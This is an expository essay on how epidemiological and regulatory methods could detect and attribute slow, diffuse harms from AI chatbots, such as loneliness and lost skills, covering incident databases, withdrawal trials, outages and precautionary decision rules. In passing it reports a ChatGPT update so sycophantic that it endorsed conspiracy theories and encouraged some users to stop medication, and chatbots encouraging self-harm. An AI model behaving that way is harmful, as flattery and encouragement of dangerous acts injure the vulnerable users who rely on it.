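| Harmful conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Total harmful conversations | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that reaches the news | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 30 |

The database count triples, although each conversation is only half as likely to do harm. The total amount of harm rises by half.

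In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemiology to separate use from harm. They define a narrow question, estimate harm and exposure in two periods, and then classify the trend.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

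If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Their main example concerns American users who seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. From OpenAI's figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots, they calculate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, they classify the trend as mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. When they allow for uncertainty in the estimates, they assign a probability of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

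The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, which used conversations OpenAI had selected because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI says these error rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimates also assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as ChatGPT. The "mitigating" label is therefore based mostly on OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better on its own tests.

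The same example shows how misleading raw counts can be. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, also divide incident counts by exposure, but they correct for late reports and media attention as well. They then try to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

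Epidemiologists correct for late reports by looking at how long past reports took to arrive. If 40% of incidents usually reach a database within a month, and it has 8 reports about last month, the final number will probably be about 20. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, so without the correction recent months would look safer than they were.

Self-driving cars are a useful test because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how far their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a significant match, so late reporting can't be the main reason for the mismatch. The two sources put the cars in the same phase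 in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch arises because California's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes a few incidents in other states. But someone with only the database would still have misjudged when crashes in California were becoming more or less common.

The number of incidents in the database stayed nearly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. However, the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so these data don't establish that the cars became safer.

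Deepfakes have no measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven for cars, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also used Google searches to adjust for media attention. After these adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. They link the rise to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but this is doubtful because both seem to date from 2023. Bookmarks are also a weak measure of exposure because they don't show how many deepfakes people make or how many others see them.

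Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the phase of a harm and that experts have to interpret the results. News reports tracked car crashes poorly even though crashes are easy to see, so such reports are unlikely to track a gradual rise in loneliness.

### Reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes schemes in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report what happened. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

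Their model is VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report is weak evidence that a vaccine caused an illness, because people fall ill for many reasons. But when an illness is reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, officials investigate. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Analysis of VAERS reports later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

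Collecting reports isn't enough if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the combined complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from looking at them together.

Social media already works as an informal reporting scheme. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suggest that this slower problem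 was harder to fix, and that personal stories put less pressure on OpenAI than many similar complaints did.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used such posts more systematically. They had a language model search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI, including anxiety about it. The model selected 575,000 posts, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of the selected posts, and psychological distress applied to 14%.

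A manual check found that 70% of the selected posts were about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 were not. The study reports that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but that figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, while in the full collection rejected posts outnumber selected ones by about nine to one. Adjusting for this difference lowers the figure to roughly 80%, which is still uncertain because the sample contained only one missed post.

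The method is fast. Posts about grief over a lost AI companion jumped within days both when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and when it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. But Reddit users are disproportionately young, male and American, and more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer. The posts contained too little about broad social problems, such as concentration of power, to justify a separate category. A rise in posts, like a rise in news reports, is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were using AI.

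### Slow harms and early signals

To report a harm, people have to notice it and connect it to AI. Someone whose mental arithmetic has declined over five years may do neither. Journalists need an event to write about, and Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news favour dramatic incidents reported in English. A company's classifier can detect a harm the user hasn't noticed, but only if the text contains recognisable signs of it, and a shrinking attention span may leave none.

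Dividing by exposure can make a delayed harm look rarer than it is. Suppose AI use doubles every year and a harm appears three years after the use that caused it. This year's cases then come from a year when use was an eighth of what it is now. If researchers divide those cases by this year's use, the harm will look eight times rarer than it is. Correcting for late reports doesn't help, because that correction covers only the time between the harm and the report.

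A cluster of reports can still give an early signal if the problem is specific and normally rare. Suppose a scheme usually receives two reports a month of a particular delusion, and one month it receives nine. If reports arrive independently, chance alone would produce nine or more in about one month in 4,000. Seven extra reports of loneliness would go unnoticed in a scheme that normally receives 2,000 a month. Publicity can also create a cluster, so investigators would need to check whether the cases began before the first news story.

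Losing access to an AI system can also reveal changes that happened slowly. People's attachment to GPT-4o had presumably grown over months, but the wave of grief on Reddit came when they lost access to it. A long outage might similarly reveal that people have lost skills. If many programmers reported that they could no longer fix errors they used to handle alone, researchers would know which skill to test.

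## Working out whether AI caused a trend

A survey or a cluster of reports can show that something is getting worse without showing why. Biologists around Seattle knew for about twenty years that coho salmon were dying in city streams before they traced the deaths to a single chemical.

### From dead salmon to a tyre additive

Coho salmon returning to spawn would swim in circles, gape at the surface and die. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* reports that more than 90% of returning adults can die in a year in the worst streams. By 2011, scientists had largely ruled out disease, common pesticides, heat, low oxygen and ammonia, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound. Deaths were most common in streams that received the most road runoff, but that runoff contains thousands of substances.

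By 2018, chemists had noticed that toxic runoff resembled water in which they had soaked ground-up tyres. Tian et al. (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, started from this tyre water. Slides by Kolodziej, Tian and colleagues (2021) give the numbers. The tyre water killed 98.5% of 135 young coho, while all 125 control fish survived. It contained 2,216 chemical "features" (signals from molecules or their fragments). The team separated the mixture by chemical properties, put young salmon in each part, kept the part that killed them and split it again. The number of features fell to 1,355, 659, 225 and finally 4.

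*Effect-Directed Nontarget Analysis Identifies 6PPD-q as Cause of Urban Runoff Mortality Syndrome*, a case study by ITRC, a coalition of American state regulators, adds that the team identified eleven known compounds, none of which killed the fish. The main remaining feature matched nothing in the databases. Tian then realised that it could be a product of 6PPD, an additive that protects tyres by reacting with ozone. When the team exposed 6PPD to ozone, they got the same molecule, now called 6PPD-quinone, and it killed coho within hours.

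They still had to show that fish in streams are exposed to lethal concentrations of the chemical. All 18 samples of road runoff contained it at more than the concentration that kills half the fish, and it was present in six of the seven creeks they sampled during die-offs.

Researchers could test a chatbot's features in a similar way, by switching off memory, flattery or a warm tone and checking whether the effect disappears. The Kirk trials did this for warmth. But ITRC warns that the salmon method worked because the chemical kills quickly, while most pollutants have slower, non-lethal effects. Tian's team could test a fraction with five small fish in a day, whereas testing one chatbot feature for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,140 people, possibly for months.

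### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Researchers who can't isolate a cause this way have to judge it from several kinds of evidence. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped link smoking to lung cancer, listed nine things to consider: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality (whether the cause came first), gradient (whether more exposure goes with more harm), plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. He meant them to help researchers decide whether another explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does, and he rejected using them as rules.

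If heavy chatbot users were 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than light users, that would be weak evidence that everyday chatbot use makes people lonelier, because other differences between the groups could easily produce a gap that small. For example, if 20% of heavy users and 10% of light users had recently gone through a break-up, and a break-up raised loneliness by one standard deviation, that alone would produce the gap. Hill's evidence on smoking was much stronger. Doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers, and any other explanation would need a factor almost inseparable from smoking.

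Temporality is also a problem, because loneliness may come first and lead people to use chatbots. This can create a dose-response pattern if the loneliest people chat the most. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) argues that dose-response patterns are weaker evidence of causation than commonly thought, because a third factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome can easily produce them. So the finding by Fang and colleagues that heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier at the end of a month adds only a little evidence that chatbot use causes loneliness.

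Specificity helped researchers trace the salmon deaths to tyres. *Treading Water* reports that tyre water killed adult coho but not the closely related chum salmon, and road runoff had shown the same pattern. Loneliness has too many causes for a match like that. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest negative controls instead, which are outcomes that the exposure could not have affected. Researchers could use a 2021 survey to check how lonely the heavy chatbot users of 2026 were at that time. If they were already lonelier than other people, chatbots can't explain that part of the gap.

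Plausibility doesn't settle much either, because opposite effects can both be plausible. A chatbot could reduce social contact by replacing a question to a colleague, or increase it by saving an hour that someone then spends with friends. Hill thought that experiments could provide the strongest support for a causal claim, and one of his examples was seeing what happens when people stop smoking.

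### Taking AI away from people who use it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. Having the control group stop for a day made the study's purpose harder to guess and gave people a reason to stay in it.

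In one study, a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect the use of other companies' assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report that themselves. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

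| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

Mood and general well-being did not detectably change. When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the people on the long break described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. About 8% said they had asked other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

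The loneliness result is suggestive but uncertain. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had planned for effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero.

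The control group also lost more people over the two weeks, 26% compared with 14% of the treatment group. If the controls who left were 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and the people who left the treatment group were typical of it, the dropouts alone would create a gap of 0.10 standard deviations between the groups. The analysis used the answers people gave before leaving, which helps only if those answers predict how they felt later.

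Zhao and colleagues also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together instead of comparing only the first and last. They report similar estimates from a check closer to the original plan. No analysis can remove the effect of people knowing they had given up AI, or of the bonus being $80 in one group and $5.71 in the other.

The follow-up figure doesn't show that the benefit grew, because its interval, calculated the same way, runs from about −0.30 to −0.03 and easily includes the earlier estimate. It also isn't a clean washout test, because the treatment group reported using AI less than the control group even after the break. Among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.

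People who had held a ChatGPT account longer benefited more from the break, but people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not. This could mean that the effect depends on years of habit, or that early adopters differ in some other way. Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would refuse.

A withdrawal trial measures the effect of stopping, and we can infer the effect of starting from it only if we assume that stopping fully reverses that effect. Suppose someone asked friends for help ten times a week before getting a chatbot, four times while using it and seven times after giving it up. The trial would show a difference of three requests a week, although the chatbot had reduced them by six. Some changes persist even when people lose access. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer-support agents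 who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages.

### Staggered rollouts

When a technology reaches some places before others, the places that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until the general public could join in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 American colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. Most of the dates came from archived copies of Facebook's front page.

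Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose depression rises from 25% to 29% of students at a college that gets Facebook, and from 22% to 24% at one still waiting. The estimated effect is

(29 − 25) − (24 − 22) = 2 percentage points

The permanent gap between the colleges cancels out, and so does anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The American payroll study of young workers uses similar logic to compare occupations.

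The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. This assumption could have been wrong, because selective colleges got Facebook earlier and their students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues checked whether the gap had been widening before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

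Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This equals an estimated rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was larger among students whose characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it seemed to grow over the two and a half years the data covered.

ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so the best opportunities for such a study now are schools, hospitals and firms that introduce AI at different times. Many people in them will already use AI elsewhere. If a school licence raises the share of pupils using a chatbot from 70% to 90%, only a fifth of pupils are new users. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations per new user would then average 0.02 across the school, and researchers would need 25 times as many pupils to detect it.

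### Bans, outages and sudden model changes

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used public GitHub records to compare software developers there with developers in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. It found that when Italians lost access, their output of new projects, code changes and proposed contributions fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

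Kreitmeir and Raschky had studied the same ban and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of code, though less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it. Bonabi and colleagues, who used a four-month window, argue that a few days is too short because programming projects move through longer cycles. They assume that Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as their neighbours, and a longer window leaves more time for something else to affect developers in Italy.

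Outages are shorter but far more common. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025 and used it to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days later and 123% three days later, but this rebound was not statistically significant. Over all four days, releases were about 15% lower than usual.

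The study has good negative controls. During outages, programs already running kept trading at their normal rate, and the same operators released other kinds of software as usual. A general internet failure would probably have disrupted both.

An outage study assumes that the timing of outages is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption can fail when heavy demand causes the outage. Of the incidents with a stated cause, 19% came from overload, and busy days may also be days when developers release more code. If so, the fall in releases during outages would look smaller than it was. Providers gave no cause for 95% of incidents, so Wu could not simply exclude the overloads.

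Bans and outages mostly reveal effects that start and stop quickly. If long-term users perform worse during an outage, they may have lost skill or may only be missing a tool they normally use. To distinguish the two, researchers could compare these users during the outage with similar people who had never used AI.

A sudden model change can also act as an experiment, but it compares one version of AI with another. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise on Reddit in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. Everyone on the forum experienced the same release, so there was no comparison group, and the new model may also have attracted different people.

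The later removal of GPT-4o is more informative because access to the model changed several times. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash. Rowe and colleagues counted grief posts and found that they jumped in August 2025 and again when OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

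An older example is the companion app Replika, which altered its chatbots without warning in 2023. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School paper on the change. The share of posts on Replika's Reddit forum that concerned mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. This is good evidence that losing a familiar companion upset some people, but it doesn't show whether having the companion had been bad for them.

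AI companies could run much better studies by randomly choosing which users receive a new model first. Everyone would get it eventually, and the users still waiting would form the comparison group that the Reddit studies lack.

### When other people's use matters

Most of these designs assume that each person's outcome is independent of what others do. This assumption often fails with AI. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, all using a chatbot, and each has a 10% chance. If one applicant loses the chatbot, their chance might fall to 6%. A trial would correctly find that the chatbot helps individuals. But if all 100 lost it, ten would still get jobs, so the average chance would still be 10%.

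Interference can also hide a harm. Suppose everyone who gives up AI asks other people for help three more times a week. Someone who gives it up alone gains three conversations a week, but if everyone in a town gave it up, the average person would gain six, because they would also receive three extra requests. Zhao and colleagues' trial could have underestimated the social effect of AI for this reason, since most of the participants' friends presumably kept using it.

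*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* describes how chatbots adapt to their users, so that two people with the same daily use of the same product may receive quite different treatments. A trial can still estimate the average effect of access, but researchers may be unable to say which version of the treatment caused it.

Researchers can capture much of the interference by randomising whole schools, firms or towns. Friends and competitors in the same place then gain or lose AI together. The cost is a larger sample, because people in one place resemble each other, as pupils at the same school do in PISA. The required number of people increases by a factor of

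1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each place and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between places. If ρ is 0, people in the same place are no more alike than strangers and the factor is 1. If ρ is 1, everyone in a place gives the same answer, so measuring a hundred people there is no better than measuring one.

The table applies this to a trial with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The values of ρ are only illustrative.

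| What researchers randomise | People measured in each | ρ | Factor | People per group | Places per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | none | 1 | 1,570 | none |
| Firms | 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 5,417 | 109 |
| Schools | 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 9,342 | 94 |
| Towns | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 17,254 | 18 |

Measuring more pupils at each school soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.05, the trial would need about 79 schools per group however many pupils each school had. The Italian study is an extreme case of this weakness because its 88,022 developers lived in only three countries. If differences between countries accounted for just a thousandth of the variation in how the developers' output changed, they would provide about as much information as 2,900 unrelated people. And only one country had a ban, so adding developers can't rule out a coincidence that affected Italy alone.

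Researchers can measure interference, the effect of some people's AI use on others, by varying the share of people who give up AI. Suppose average loneliness is 50 points in schools where nobody gives up AI and 45 where everyone does. In schools where a random half give it up, loneliness averages 48 among those pupils and 49 among their classmates. Comparing pupils within these mixed schools would suggest that giving up AI lowers loneliness by 1 point, even though it falls by 5 points when everyone gives up AI.

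Few towns would agree to go without AI, and an authority couldn't easily enforce it. But a school system that plans to introduce an AI tutor over three years could randomly choose the order in which schools get it. Every school would eventually get the tutor, and a comparison of schools that have it with schools still waiting would not depend on which were most eager. Schools with the tutor would still have some influence on those without it, because pupils have friends at other schools and everyone shares the same internet.

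### Social media and adolescent mental health

The dispute over social media is the closest precedent for these problems. In the United States, the number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, while social media became part of most young people's lives. Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt are the best-known proponents of the view that social media largely caused the rise. Sceptics such as Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence for a large effect is weak.

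In 2019, Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this figure combines girls with boys, and social media with activities such as watching television. They reported correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls' social media use alone.

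Experiments have also found small effects. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviation. A much larger trial before the 2020 election found that leaving Facebook improved emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviation and leaving Instagram improved it by about 0.04. The estimate from Facebook's spread across colleges, 0.085, is in the same range.

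The two sides therefore disagree partly about how to interpret a small correlation. A sceptic can say that 0.06 is too weak to explain an 83% rise. The other side can answer that a small shift across a whole population produces many new cases, and that comparing individuals misses any harm that heavy and light users share, as in Rose's town where everyone smoked. These points explain how a large effect could produce only a small correlation, but they aren't evidence that such an effect exists.

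Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions they describe as relatively strong. Even if this figure is right, other causes must account for about three quarters of the increase.

More trend graphs and one-off surveys would do little to show whether AI caused a trend. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, criticises graphs that only mark when a technology arrived, because many other things changed in the same years. It also criticises one-off surveys, because users differ from non-users in many ways and analysts can choose among many defensible calculations. It describes the college study as one of the few whose design might support a causal conclusion.

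The better designs also have limits. The paid experiments that Braghieri and colleagues review lasted one to twelve weeks, and the people who left mostly had friends who stayed. The college study avoids both problems, but it covers students in the mid-2000s, before Facebook added features such as news pages. Researchers can't repeat it on today's teenagers, because nearly all of them grew up with social media and no group is still waiting to get access. The strongest evidence therefore comes from college students using an early version of Facebook, although the debate is mostly about children using later products.

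## How much evidence should trigger action

Evidence about a slow harm can stay mixed for many years, as the dispute over social media shows. Meanwhile, companies and governments have to decide whether to change a product. Chemical regulators routinely make such decisions on incomplete evidence and have written procedures for doing so.

### When the tests disagree

EU assessors who can't settle a question with one test use weight of evidence, which means judging all the results together by their quality and consistency. The European Chemicals Agency's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023) gives the example of BCPS, a chemical used to make heat-resistant plastics. Its bioconcentration factor in fish was 82, far below the EU's limit of 2,000, and computer models had also predicted little build-up.

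Unlike fish, air-breathing animals can't lose a chemical through gills, and BCPS had the properties that assessors look for when they suspect a chemical builds up in them. Researchers had found it in people and in wildlife at several levels of the food chain. Guillemots, cormorants and seals carried higher concentrations than the fish they ate. In rats, it collected in fat and had a half-life of 12 days. In 2023 regulators classed BCPS as very persistent and very bioaccumulative despite the fish result.

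The fish test was still good evidence about fish. Similarly, a four-week trial that found no harm to adults would give regulators little evidence about harm to teenagers who use a chatbot for years.

Assessors also use evidence from similar chemicals, a method called read-across. For PFHpA, one of the PFAS, they relied partly on tests of closely related chemicals. Read-across could be useful for AI, because a company may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

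The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, divides the decision to control a chemical into stages. A committee of 31 experts first checks whether the chemical meets screening criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport and toxicity. It then writes a risk profile to judge whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough harm to justify global action. If so, the committee assesses possible control measures, including their social and economic effects. Under the treaty, the committee can't stop a proposal merely because full scientific certainty is lacking. The member countries then decide whether to eliminate or restrict the chemical. They restricted DDT but still allow its use against malaria.

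This order keeps arguments about cost from influencing the judgment of whether a chemical is harmful. An expert panel on AI could likewise screen first for effects that continue after use stops, build up and reach many people, then estimate the harm, and only then compare remedies.

### How long warnings went unheeded

The European Environment Agency (EEA) examined past failures in two reports, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. Asbestos is one of the longest cases. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who warned in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who said that nine others from his workroom had died at about thirty. Nobody checked the man's claim, and the doctor added that factories now took more care over dust.

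Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931, after a survey found lung disease in 66% of long-serving workers, but did not fully ban asbestos until 1998. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* notes that the American ban came 126 years after Deane's warning. Governments acted faster on CFCs, agreeing in 1987 to limit them, 13 years after scientists warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

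Gee and Greenberg call one cause of delay the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became less dusty over that time. Companies could therefore attribute any new evidence of harm to older, dustier conditions, and nobody could prove otherwise for decades. An AI developer could similarly attribute harm to an older model whenever a study takes longer than a model stays on the market. The developer might be right, so researchers would need to check whether the new model still has the trait that caused the harm.

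EEA's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the 2013 report, also blames short political and financial horizons, vested interests and large investments that companies want to recover first. With PFAS, authorities also relied for a long time on voluntary industry measures and had no accepted way to extrapolate from a few well-studied compounds to the rest, according to *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*.

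Delaying action can increase harm. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace, which estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviews a study which found that each five-year delay in cutting mercury emissions reduces the policy's effect by 14%, because mercury already in the environment keeps circulating.

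### How common false alarms are

The EEA picked most of its cases because the warnings had turned out to be right, so those cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk didn't exist.

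Only four of the 88 cases qualified. American authorities required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, planned to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, were slow to allow food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

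Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of this analysis because it labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". If all the uncertain cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. The 88 cases are also ones that somebody had complained about, so four out of 88 is not the share of all precautionary measures that prove unnecessary. Estimating that share would require a random sample of all such measures.

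The definition also leaves out alarms that led to no regulation. One such alarm, the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, lowered vaccination rates in Britain. A poorly supported warning about AI could similarly drive people away from a chatbot that was helping them.

### A simple decision rule

EEA's *Conclusions*, from the 2001 report, argues that the level of proof should depend on the costs of being wrong in either direction. A simple rule makes this precise. If p is the probability that a product is harmful, L the loss that acting now would avoid if it is, and C the cost of acting, then regulators should act when

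p × L > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / L.

Suppose a company could switch off a chatbot's memory for five years while researchers study whether it makes people lonelier. Users value the feature at $20 million a year, so switching it off costs $100 million. If memory is harmful, it does $200 million of damage a year, and switching it off now instead of after the study avoids $1 billion of damage, assuming the damage stops as soon as the feature does. Under these assumptions, the company should switch it off if the probability of harm is above 10% ($100 million divided by $1 billion).

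Suppose that five years of use would leave people lonelier for another 20 years, at the same annual cost. Acting now would avoid $5 billion of damage, and the required probability would fall to 2%. If the feature is more valuable to users, the required probability rises in proportion.

| Yearly value of the feature | Damage stops with use | Damage lasts 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 2% |
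| $120 million | 60% | 12% |

These figures count future losses in full. Discounting them by 3% a year would raise the 2% to about 2.6%.

The EEA's closing chapter makes the same argument about irreversibility. Authorities can cancel a precaution that proves unnecessary, with only some time lost, but they can't undo an irreversible harm they failed to act on. Some lost benefits are irreversible too. The EEA's own list of false alarms includes food irradiation, which could have reduced dangerous germs in food, and the illnesses it might have prevented can't be undone. Losing a chatbot that persuades someone in crisis to call a doctor would be the same kind of loss. C must therefore include such losses, and a regulator who counts only a company's lost revenue will act too readily.

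### Who estimates and who decides

Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how severely, but they have no special authority to decide what a lost friendship is worth, or whether harm to teenagers should count for more than a benefit to adults. This is a reason to separate risk assessment from risk management, as the National Research Council committee proposed in 1983.

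*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that mixing scientific assessment with policy decisions lets officials tailor an assessment to the policy they want, or present a political choice as a scientific result. Its main example is a 2025 executive order on American nuclear regulation. The regulator had long assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Without citing new evidence, the order told the regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits. An AI company similarly combines assessment and decision when it picks the tests for its own model and then declares the model fit for release.

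Separation doesn't prevent delay. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom the essay cites, thought risk assessors tried to be precise about things that can't be measured precisely. He feared that ever finer measurement could become a permanent reason not to act on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. The EEA calls this "paralysis by analysis". *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* argues that decades of further research on substances such as lead, asbestos and PCBs largely confirmed what scientists already knew.

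The decision rule helps tell useful research from stalling. If experts put the probability of harm between 20% and 50%, and the threshold for action is only 2%, narrowing the range won't change the decision. If their estimates run from 1% to 20%, a study could change the decision, and waiting may be worthwhile if the study is quick. Nader's objection is weaker for harms that nobody has noticed, because measurement is the only way to find them.

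### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include harm to public health or to society as a whole, so a diffuse harm could qualify. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Damage to friendships from a chatbot's flattery may not meet that condition, since much weaker models can flatter.

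A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how providers can comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code mentions public mental health as an example of a further risk, but providers first judge whether it is systemic for their model. Incident reports would rarely reveal a diffuse harm, because they cover serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

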